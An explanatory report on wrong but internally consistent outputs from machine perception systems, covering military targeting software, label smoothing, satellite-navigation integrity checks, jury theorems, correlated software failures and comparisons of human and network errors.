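# Internally Consistent False Outputs from Machine Perception and Whether Human Operators Can Detect Them

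## What an internally consistent false output is

Machine perception is software that turns sensor data (images, radar, sound, satellite signals) into labels, positions, tracks or warnings. People who drive, fly, read medical scans or pick military targets increasingly act on its output. The *operator* is the person who reads the output and acts on it or approves an action. An *internally consistent false output* is a wrong output whose parts agree with one another, so the output itself shows no sign of a fault. An *inconsistent output* is a wrong output whose parts conflict, flicker or break a known rule. For example, a label may change from one second to the next, or two readings on the same screen may contradict each other.

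We need evidence to determine whether operators catch consistent errors less often, even if it seems obvious that they would. It helps to know first where the consistency comes from.

### From sensor to operator

The sensor itself leaves out information. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, points out in a piece on military AI that an infrared satellite feed carries no colour and that a satellite positioning signal is never exact to the millimetre. Next, a detector searches each image for objects, draws a box around each candidate and gives it a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. It discards candidates that score below a set threshold.

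One vehicle in fifty frames yields fifty boxes, so boxes alone give an analyst little information. A tracker links the boxes over time and gives each object a lasting identity. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers at Ukraine's defence ministry, add tracking to drone surveillance for this reason in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*. To save computing power, such systems may process only about five frames a second, so a vehicle can jump across the picture between two frames, and the tracker has to determine whether it is the same vehicle.

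A classifier then assigns a category. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes the whole chain for a system that recognises traffic signs from a moving car. The classifier receives the region around a sign, cropped with a 20 percent margin on each side, computes a probability for each of 41 categories and outputs the most probable one. A smoothing step follows, and a small dashboard screen shows the live video with boxes, labels and confidences drawn on it.

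Military systems often display their final output on a map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, which drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen. A person is supposed to validate the label.

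### The truck and the launcher

In a hypothetical case, a drone circles over a road junction where an army supply truck is stopped. On the operator's screen, the truck's label flickers between "truck" and "launcher" (a vehicle that fires rockets), with confidence varying between 0.5 and 0.7. With different software, the label for the same truck is "launcher" on every frame at a confidence of 0.96, and the map shows a launcher symbol at the matching point. The flickering label gives the operator a reason to look again, but the steady one doesn't, even though it is wrong on every frame.

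The choice of vehicles is realistic. The test videos of Kostiv and colleagues have separate classes for trucks and for heavy equipment, which includes rocket launchers.

The map symbol may not be independent evidence that the detection is correct. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes how the early Maven team paired its detection algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that works out a detected object's coordinates and plots them on a map. A symbol made this way repeats any mistake in the detection. According to CSIS, detections from an outside AI system can now also flow into Maven, where AI assistants answer questions about them in ordinary language. An operator who asked such an assistant about the junction could get a fluent confirmation based on the same yellow box.

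The steady display may even have begun as a flickering one. Mishra and colleagues trace flicker to motion blur, passing obstructions, oncoming headlights and an unstable detector, and they suppress it. Their software keeps the last five labels for each tracked sign, takes the most frequent, and "locks" it when it is common and confident enough. Formally, label *c* locks when

Count(*c*) ≥ τ and mean confidence(*c*) > δ,

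and a rival label *c\** replaces it only when

Count(*c\**) ≥ τ and mean confidence(*c\**) > mean confidence(*c*) + Δ.

In the truck example, with made-up thresholds τ = 3, δ = 0.6 and Δ = 0.1, the classifier labels three of five frames "launcher" at 0.80 and two "truck" at 0.70, so "launcher" locks. A moment later, the window holds three "truck" readings at 0.85 and two "launcher" readings at 0.80. The correct label, "truck", now has more readings and a higher average, but the screen still shows "launcher" because "truck" would need an average above 0.90 to replace it.

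The smoothing step raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over frame-by-frame labelling, and the replacement rule exists because its designers expected some locks to be wrong. But the smoothing that removes noise also hides disagreement between the frame-by-frame labels from the operator. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, similarly retains a confirmed object that drops out of view for up to two missed detections in a row, if the last real detection scored at least 0.5.

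Engineers also use such conflicts to detect errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for catching perception failures, including monitors that look for inconsistencies in the output. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) tested one such monitor by randomly altering labels and boxes in driving data. The monitor found every altered label, with two extra false alarms, but only 27 of 34 displaced boxes. Random changes probably conflict with the surrounding data, so the test provides little evidence about whether the monitor would catch a label that is wrong from the first frame to the last.

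### Three kinds of consistency

"Consistent" can mean several things, and an output can have one kind of consistency without the others.

*Consistency between the parts of one output* means that the label, box, confidence, speed and map position are compatible. An output with the label "launcher" and a box the size of a motorcycle would be inconsistent.

*Consistency over time or repeated runs* means that the software gives the same answer from frame to frame or run to run. Mishra and colleagues measure it as the share of consecutive frame pairs in which an object's label does not change, and they warn that "high consistency does not imply correctness". A ten-frame track whose label changes five times has four unchanged pairs out of nine and scores 44 percent. The truck mislabeled a "launcher" in every frame scores 100 percent.

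Language models make a similar kind of steady error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's standard answer to a question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a *self-consistent error*. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. The team also scored automatic error detectors by how often they ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one (0.5 is chance). On science questions answered by one Llama model, a method that measures how much the sampled answers vary scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. That drop is nearly inevitable, since the answers in a self-consistent error don't vary in meaning. It is more telling that a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and doesn't depend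 on this variation, also fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

Longer reasoning may not help either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two separately drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, so agreement between runs became weaker evidence of correctness. Both papers concern text models and automatic checks, so their findings apply only by analogy to a person watching a screen.

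*Consistency between sources* means that a second drone, a radar or a scout on the ground reports the same thing. This agreement can be very valuable if the other source is *independent evidence*, meaning information about the world that did not pass through the source of the error. The map symbol at the junction is not independent evidence. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one model made self-consistent errors and found that a model from another developer consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of them.

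*Plausibility* differs from consistency in that it is the fit between an output and what the operator expects. The two often occur together, but a steady "launcher" label in the car park of a children's hospital is consistent and implausible, while a flickering one beside a known rocket battery is inconsistent and plausible. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) are describing plausibility when they write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors often show up as "plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures".

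Software can produce plausible errors because it has learned what is typical. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images by using pictures of objects with an essential part missing. The models' answers often described the missing part as visible. An operator who also expected the part to be there would have little reason to question the answer.

### Where such outputs come from

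The causes of flicker listed earlier (a blur, a headlight, a branch in the way) are all temporary, whereas a steady error usually requires a lasting cause.

A false output can be internally consistent because everything downstream shares the same bad input. A fixed fault, such as a positioning feed that is 300 metres off, moves the box, the track and the map symbol together, so they still agree. Random camera noise, by contrast, changes from frame to frame and tends to make labels jump.

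Another cause is a misleading pattern that the model picked up in training. Suppose every launcher in the training pictures stood under camouflage netting. The model may then label a truck under netting as a launcher from every angle, with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues note that neural networks can be confident and wrong at once. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report on a US Air Force test, describes a target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions and badly after a subtle change. Its real success rate was nearer 25 percent, and the report attributes the poor performance to too little of the right kind of data.

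An outdated database can also produce a consistent false output, even when the sensor and the model work correctly. If the record for the junction still lists a launcher site that closed years ago, the map, the target list and the briefing will all match. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people who checked the strike site against old records, without comparing new satellite photos with earlier ones, would have had little reason to question its military use.

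The last origin is deliberate deception. *Spoofing* means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Deceivers can also alter the scene, for example by painting lines on a road that a car's software mistakes for a lane. Bruce Draper, a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told FlightGlobal (2020) that camouflage is an attempt to spoof the human visual system, and that sensing increasingly relies on AI. A competent deceiver has good reason to make the false output internally consistent, which an accidental fault does only by chance.

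### Errors by the machine and errors by the operator

The standard terms come from signal detection theory. *Beyond detection rate* explains that an observer decides a signal is present when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the decision criterion. If the signal is a launcher, boxing a real launcher is a *hit* and overlooking one is a *miss*. Labelling the truck a launcher is a *false alarm*, and leaving the truck unlabelled is a *correct rejection*. Designers often accept more false alarms to avoid misses. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that false alarms typically reduce users' trust in an automated aid less than misses do.

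The operator has a different detection task, in which the signal is an error in the machine's output. Rejecting the false "launcher" label is a hit, and rejecting a correct label is a false alarm. An operator can catch more errors simply by distrusting everything, so researchers usually correct experimental results for this with a sensitivity score, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. An operator who rejects 80 percent of wrong labels and 20 percent of right ones scores 1.68. One who rejects 50 percent of wrong labels and 5 percent of right ones scores 1.64. The two tell right labels from wrong ones about equally well, although the first catches far more errors.

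*Automation bias*, one of two opposing habits in operators, is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, who call it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a *commission error*, the operator acts on a wrong output, for instance by approving a strike on the truck. In an *omission error*, the operator misses something because the machine did not report it. If the software overlooks a real launcher, for example, the screen shows an ordinary road with no boxes, which is a highly consistent display.

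*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as reliable as one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the example of the USS Vincennes crew, who in 1988 overrode a machine's correct identification of an airliner.

A single commission error does not prove automation bias. Someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes act on a wrong output, and following the system may still be reasonable. To show bias, a study has to compare the operator's reliance with the system's actual accuracy.

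### What the operator can add

An operator can catch a consistent error only by using information from outside the output, such as their own experience. *Assessing Military Professionals' Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions* summarises recognition-primed decision theory, which came out of studies of fire commanders, military leaders and other experts. The theory holds that experienced people recognise cues, form expectations from earlier cases and imagine how a course of action would unfold. The drone operator may remember how launchers usually park, or know that a supply convoy was due at the junction that morning.

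People also have a sense of what would be odd. *Scene grammar shapes the way we interact with objects* describes the rules people learn about which things belong where, such as that a pot goes in the kitchen and a football does not go in the fridge. The traffic-sign classifier receives only the sign and a narrow margin around it, so it cannot check the sign against most of the scene. Other systems do use context. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that the surrounding scene helps vision-language models identify objects that belong there but makes it harder for them to identify objects that do not. People are also slower and less accurate with objects in the wrong place. An operator who has spent the morning looking for a launcher may not find it odd to be shown one.

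Human and machine errors may also look different to an observer. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that people's mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of their knowledge and come with an "I don't know", while a language model is as confident when wrong as when right. The piece is an essay and is mostly about chatbots. If the argument also holds for perception systems, the hesitation that warns one colleague about another's judgement will often be missing.

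### The hypothesis

This report examines whether operators are worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones when the wrong outputs are internally consistent. There are decent reasons to expect this. Operators can take a flickering label as a warning, but a steady false label looks just like a steady true one. Operators may also miss more errors when a system has long been accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

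A steady wrong label could also be easier to catch than a flickering one. Operators who see flicker all day may learn to ignore it, or wait for the label to settle and accept the result. A steady label leaves them more time to study the vehicle, and a consistent error in an absurd place might be the easiest of all to catch. A fair test would show people the same truck with the same wrong label, steady for some and flickering for others, and keep the label equally plausible for both groups. An experiment that only compares right advice with wrong advice can show how often people follow a mistaken machine, but not whether consistency influenced them.

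## Why agreement between sources can fail to expose an error

An operator who doubts the "launcher" label will probably check whether another source agrees with it. Agreement may be strong evidence that the label is correct, or it may be no evidence at all because both sources made the same mistake, and the display can look identical either way. Statisticians, navigation engineers and software engineers have each explained part of why this happens, mostly without considering operators.

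### Two flags on one vehicle

Suppose 10 percent of the vehicles that stop at the junction are launchers. One program watches them through the drone's camera and another through a radar. Each program flags 90 percent of launchers and, wrongly, 10 percent of other vehicles. (The numbers are invented.)

If 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, and the camera program flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 other vehicles, a vehicle flagged by the camera has a 50 percent chance of being a launcher. If the radar program errs independently, it also flags 81 of those 90 launchers but only 9 of the 90 other vehicles, so a vehicle with both flags has a 90 percent chance of being a launcher. If the radar display merely copies the camera's label, the operator still sees two flags, but they appear on all 180 vehicles and the chance stays at 50 percent.

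Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in odds. A flag is nine times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by nine:

1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or nine to one.

A copied flag multiplies them by one.

Two programs are independent here if, among vehicles of the same kind, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Good programs can meet this definition and still agree often, because both respond to launchers. Even partial copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If the radar display copies the camera half the time, two flags give only a 63 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. The copying raises the share of the camera's correct flags that the radar confirms only slightly, from 90 percent to 95, but it raises the share of false alarms that the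 radar confirms from 10 percent to 55.

More sources don't necessarily help. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) adds a rare hidden failure to this kind of calculation. In its police line-up example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. In a badly run line-up, 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1 percent of line-ups are badly run and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. If only one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten who all agree are weaker evidence than three.

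The same thing happens at the junction if, for 1 percent of vehicles, a hidden fault makes every program report a launcher whether or not one is there. The probability of a launcher is then 82 percent with two flags and 88 percent with three, but only 80 percent with ten. Each working program misses one launcher in ten, so ten of them would all flag a real launcher only about a third of the time, and unanimous flags start to suggest the fault. Nine flags and one dissent would be nearly conclusive evidence of a launcher, because no program dissents when this fault occurs. Real faults are less uniform, and if this one let a program dissent occasionally, nine flags out of ten would be weaker evidence.

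### The residual test and its blind spot

Many systems combine measurements instead of counting flags, and they come with a consistency check. Engineers write the readings as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *x* is the unknown quantity (a position, say), *H* is a known table of numbers that converts any *x* into the readings it should produce, and *e* is the error in the readings. The system chooses the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best, usually by making the squared misfits as small as possible. The *residual* is the gap that remains between what the sensors report and what the estimate says they should report:

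*r* = *z* − *Hx̂*.

If the residual is larger than ordinary noise would explain, the system raises an alarm.

Suppose two instruments measure the distance to the same object, which is 100 metres away, and the best-fitting estimate is the average of their readings. If one reads 110 and the other 100, the estimate is 105 and the residuals are +5 and −5, so the alarm goes off. If both read 110, the estimate is 110 and both residuals are zero, so the alarm does not go off, even though the estimate is now wrong by 10 metres instead of 5.

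The general case takes two lines. Add an error of the form *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any shift in the unknown quantity. The readings are now exactly what a true value of *x* + *c* would have produced, so the best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*,

which is the old one. This holds however large *c* is. Every other error splits into a part of this form and a part that shows. When one instrument is wrong by 10, the errors (10, 0) are the sum of (5, 5), which moves the estimate and leaves no trace, and (5, −5), which triggers the alarm.

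Satellite navigation receivers run this check as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. A receiver has four unknowns, three for its position and one for the offset of its clock. With five or more satellites, it has more range measurements than it needs, and Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* explains that this makes a consistency check possible. RAIM's designers assumed that at most one satellite would fail at a time. *New Advanced RAIM with Improved Availability for Detecting Constellation-wide Faults* (Lee, 2013) shows that if a whole constellation (a system of satellites such as GPS or Europe's Galileo) has an error of the form *Hc*, the fault is "completely invisible to RAIM".

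Consistent errors can arise by accident. Satellite navigation relies on converting between coordinates fixed to the Earth and coordinates fixed to the stars. If the data on the Earth's orientation used in this conversion are wrong, the ranges from all the satellites are wrong in ways that agree with each other.

A fault is easier to detect when it affects only some of the satellites. *Efficient Monitoring of Constellation Clock Offset Faults in Advanced RAIM* (Blanch and Walter, 2026) studies a clock update that a provider applies to only part of a constellation. If every satellite received the same clock shift, the receiver would absorb it into its own clock offset and still compute the right position. A partial update splits the satellites into two groups that disagree, and the squared residuals can reveal the disagreement.

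To expose a fault in a whole constellation, the receiver needs ranges from another constellation. If a third instrument of a different make is added to the distance example and correctly reads 100 while the other two read 110, the average is 106.7, the residuals are +3.3, +3.3 and −6.7, and the alarm goes off. However, the alarm doesn't show which reading is right, and the only correct reading has the largest residual. A rule that discards the outlier would therefore discard the correct reading. Similarly, two frozen sensors on an aircraft once outvoted a third.

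Blanch and Walter report that draft international standards set the assumed probability of a fault across a whole satellite constellation at 1 in 100 million for GPS and 2 in 10,000 for Galileo. In their baseline case, the receiver guards against a Galileo-wide fault by comparing its full position estimate with one from GPS alone. As a result, when the GPS satellites in view are badly placed, the receiver can guarantee its position only within a wide margin.

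The EU-US WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup's *Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019) treats these faults as independent events, which puts the probability that both constellations are at fault together at 2 in a trillion. That is a negligible share of the document's total budget for undetected dangerous errors, which is 1 in 10 million per landing approach. But multiplying the two fault probabilities is valid only if no single cause can produce faults in both constellations.

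The same blind spot applies directly to positions on an operator's map. For example, a residual test can't detect the error in the positioning feed that is 300 metres off. A label like "launcher" isn't a number and has no *H*, so for labels the test is only an analogy.

### Seven analysts and one picture

When sources give verdicts instead of measurements, the usual way to combine them is a vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty, if the judges err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Seven judges who are each right 60 percent of the time give a correct majority 71 percent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98 percent. But if each of the seven is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is less reliable than a single judge and is right 29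 percent of the time.

Judges who never speak to each other may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they may share evidence, concepts and methods, or sit in the same hot room, and any of these can push their judgments in the same direction. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in courtrooms and many expert panels, the judges respond to one shared body of evidence, so their judgments depend on the truth only through that evidence.

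Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seven analysts look at the same drone pictures. In 80 percent of the pictures, the view is fairly clear and each analyst is right 70 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent, camouflage netting hides the vehicle's shape and each analyst is right only 20 percent of the time. Overall, each analyst is still right 60 percent of the time.

With the common cause, a majority of the seven analysts is still right 71 percent of the time. But a majority of 101 analysts is right only 80 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent without the common cause, because adding analysts doesn't correct the errors the netting causes. Voting lowers accuracy on the netted pictures, where a lone analyst gets one in five right and a majority of seven gets about one in thirty.

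The chance that the majority is right also depends on how the vote splits. The table gives this chance, assuming a truck and a launcher were equally likely before the vote.

| Vote | Independent analysts, each right 60% of the time | Analysts who share the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 60% | 65% |
| 5–2 | 77% | 77% |
| 6–1 | 88% | 72% |
| 7–0 | 94% | 61% |

When analysts judge independently, a bigger margin always makes the majority more likely to be right. Under a formula of Condorcet's, which List (2002) reassesses in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, only the analysts' competence and the margin in votes matter, so a 7–0 vote is exactly as strong as a 54–47 vote. When the analysts share a picture, a unanimous vote is the weakest of the four possible majorities, because netted pictures produce so many unanimous errors. An operator who knew only that all seven analysts agreed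 would probably be most confident when the vote was least reliable.

Self-consistent errors in language models are an extreme case of dependence between sources, since 15 more samples from one model all come from the same source. In a majority vote by a team of drone operators, the sources are partly independent, and they become less so the more the operators' training and views of the target overlap.

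The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a dilemma that makes this hard to repair. After accounting for everything the judges share, their remaining errors may well be independent, as the theorem requires. But some of those shared circumstances are misleading, and in them the judges are wrong more often than right, which violates the theorem's other condition, that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

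### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write an anti-missile program. Each program was a small machine perception system that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether they came from a threat and whether to launch an interceptor.

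Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million more. Six never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the tests. Given their failure rates, two or more programs would have been expected to fail on the same test about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task used. More than one student handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other programs.

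The experiment is limited evidence about consistent outputs because Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of 241 results was wrong. Two programs that failed together therefore didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer, and comparing them might still have exposed the error. Knight and Leveson also warned that the finding might not extend beyond this one task. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

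*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. The results point the same way. Of 69 attempts at the original task, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million-test run, there were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. The task asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

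Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate work does not guarantee separate failures. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If we assume that two sources fail independently, we predict that both will fail at a rate equal to the square of their average failure probability. This underestimates the true rate unless the failure probability has zero variance across inputs, meaning that every input is equally hard, which is rarely the case with real inputs.

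In their coin example, two coins each come up tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would come up tails 25 percent of the time. The true figure is 26 percent (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6²), even though neither coin affects the other.

The gap is much larger when failures are rare and a few inputs are hard. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution of difficulty that they thought reasonable, in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Under that assumption, it took 17 programs to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the programs failed independently. On an input that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as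 with the netted pictures.

Sources can agree on a wrong answer for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. Two routines in different programming languages separately computed the same seven counts, and the system reported an error if any pair differed. All seven pairs matched, but three of the counts were wrong. The worst was meant to count the objects that one catalogue listed as in orbit and the other did not. It came to 932, when the correct figure was about 220.

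Both routines had used the same list of status codes, which treated every code not marked "gone" as "in orbit". For the Gemini 8 spacecraft, one catalogue ends its record at the docking with another vehicle, while the other records the landing. Both records were correct but described different events, and both routines counted this as a contradiction. A third comparison of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Rovai found it by reading the catalogue's definitions.

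Asking for an independent check may not produce one. Rovai had three AI models write new checks for this count, and 72 of the 75 programs repeated the faulty method. Even when the request included the catalogue's correct definitions, 29 of 30 programs did so.

### When agreement is good evidence

Voting is good at removing errors made by only one source. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs. When the researchers took majority votes within every possible group of three programs, the average fell to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419. At the 95th percentile, however, failures fell only from 429 to 419, probably because voting could not remove a fault shared by most of a group.

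Eckhardt and Lee show that a majority vote does at least as well on average as a single program if no input causes more than half of the possible programs to fail. For perception, this condition requires that no kind of scene fool most of the sources at once, but a competent deceiver would look for such a scene.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when it is specific. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, considers two witnesses who separately tell the same unusual story. If both were lying, they would be unlikely to invent the same one. The same reasoning applies to a scout and a drone that both report a launcher with a damaged front wheel. If two sources err independently, and each is equally likely to give any of ten wrong descriptions, they will give the same one a tenth of the time. But if both sources learned from the same pictures, even a detailed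 match may come from a mistake they both learned.

Independence is hard to confirm by testing, at least for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion runs, and a test team would need tens of billions of runs to check this. Finding out where each source gets its information is usually easier. A scout who looked at the vehicle before hearing the software's output provides a better check than another program trained on the same footage.

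### What it takes for an operator to catch the error

Good independent evidence helps only if someone uses it. For an operator to catch a consistent error, three things have to happen, and the chance of a catch is their product:

P(catch) = P(consults independent evidence) × P(evidence visibly conflicts) × P(acts on the conflict)

If, purely for illustration, an operator looks for a conflict half the time, notices it in 80 percent of those cases, and acts on 70 percent of the conflicts noticed, the operator catches only 28 percent of errors, although each step succeeds at least half the time. Training operators to act on every conflict they notice would raise the rate only to 40 percent, because they would still not look half the time. A second operator with the same 28 percent chance would raise the team's rate to 48 percent if the two failed independently, but the gain would be much smaller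 if both relied on the same screen.

Whether the evidence conflicts depends on its source. A scout with a clear view may contradict the "launcher" label at once, but a map symbol computed from the same detection never will, so the middle factor is zero and the operator won't find the error by checking the symbol carefully. Independent evidence can also be too vague to conflict with the label. For example, a report of "a large vehicle under netting" fits both a truck and a launcher.

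People can see a conflict and still not act on it. Rovai's first correction cut the 932 disagreements to 261, but 42 of those were still false. The problem was visible in a table of the results, which paired 30 explosions and 14 collisions that the corrected code counted as destroyed objects with records that had the same objects still in orbit. Rovai read the table as confirmation. The project was looking for disagreements, which may be why these looked like findings instead of mistakes.

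Consistency probably does harm mainly by making operators less likely to consult independent evidence. Suppose they consult it for 50 percent of flickering labels and 20 percent of steady ones, and the other two factors stay at 0.8 and 0.7. They then catch 28 percent of the errors in flickering labels and 11 percent of those in steady ones.

The product leaves out false alarms, so it isn't enough to show that operators have become worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose correct labels are steady and the independent evidence wrongly seems to contradict them 10 percent of the time. Operators then reject 1.4 percent of correct labels, and their sensitivity score *d′* is 1.6 for flickering errors and 1.0 for steady ones. If correct labels flicker too, operators also check and reject more of those, and the score for flickering errors falls to 1.2 while the score for steady ones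 stays at 1.0. How much flickering helps operators depends partly on how often correct labels flicker.

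## How machine and human perception errors compare in tests

An operator who can see the picture can check the software's label against their own judgement, but this helps catch false labels only if people and machines tend to be wrong about different pictures. If a truck looks like a launcher to both, even a careful second look will confirm the mistake.

Researchers have compared machine and human perception errors mostly on still pictures of everyday objects. These tests can show how often a person would contradict a wrong label. But because each picture gets only one answer, they don't test whether a wrong label is harder to catch when it stays the same than when it keeps changing.

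### Measuring shared errors

Two observers who are each right 90 percent of the time may fail on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. To tell these cases apart, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between people who rate the same things. They call the result *error consistency*. (The word refers here to two observers who err together, not to an output whose parts agree.) The formula is

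κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which the observers are both right or both wrong. The share expected by chance, *p*ₑ, follows from their accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*p*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

A kappa of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and a kappa of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a classifier each err on 10 of 100 pictures. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to match, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the pictures. Kappa measures agreement beyond this chance level. If they share one error, each also errs alone on nine pictures, so they match on 82 and kappa is 0. If they share five errors, they match on 90 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

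A person judging alone would therefore be right on nine of the machine's ten errors in the first case and on only five in the second. These are upper limits on what an operator might catch, since people may judge less well after seeing the machine's answer.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. For two equally accurate observers, kappa would be 0.44 if one copied the other on 44 percent of the pictures and judged the rest independently. If both have an error rate of ε, the person will therefore also be wrong on a share ε + κ(1 − ε) of the machine's errors.

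A low kappa does not always mean that a person would catch the machine's errors. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, the machine errs on 10 and a less skilled person errs on 40, including all of the machine's 10. The person would catch none of the machine's errors, yet kappa is only 0.29, because it can't be high when the accuracies differ this much. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match. If the software calls the truck a launcher and the operator thinks it is a bus, this counts as a shared error, even though the two answers conflict and the operator has a reason to look again.

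### People and early neural networks

In 2020 the usual software for recognising objects was the convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from labelled photographs. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 of these networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Most of the pictures were deliberately strange, such as line drawings, black silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Strange pictures are useful because people and networks both make enough errors on them to compare.

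The table gives three results for the texture-swapped pictures. ResNet-50 is a standard network, and CORnet-S is one that its designers modelled on the visual system of primates. The last column converts each kappa into the terms of the example above, as if both observers had erred on 10 percent of the pictures. (Their real error rates were higher.)

| Pair | Kappa | Errors by one observer that the other would get right, out of ten |
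|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 | 8.4 |
| Two people | 0.33 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 | 2.6 |

By these figures, a person would be a better check on a network than on another person, and a second network would be a poor check on the first. Differences in design had little effect on the agreement between networks. The highest kappa between any two, 0.79, was for an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from a different family.

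More accurate networks' errors resembled people's more closely on silhouettes, but not on texture-swapped pictures or line drawings. On ordinary photographs, their errors resembled people's less closely, but only two people took that test.

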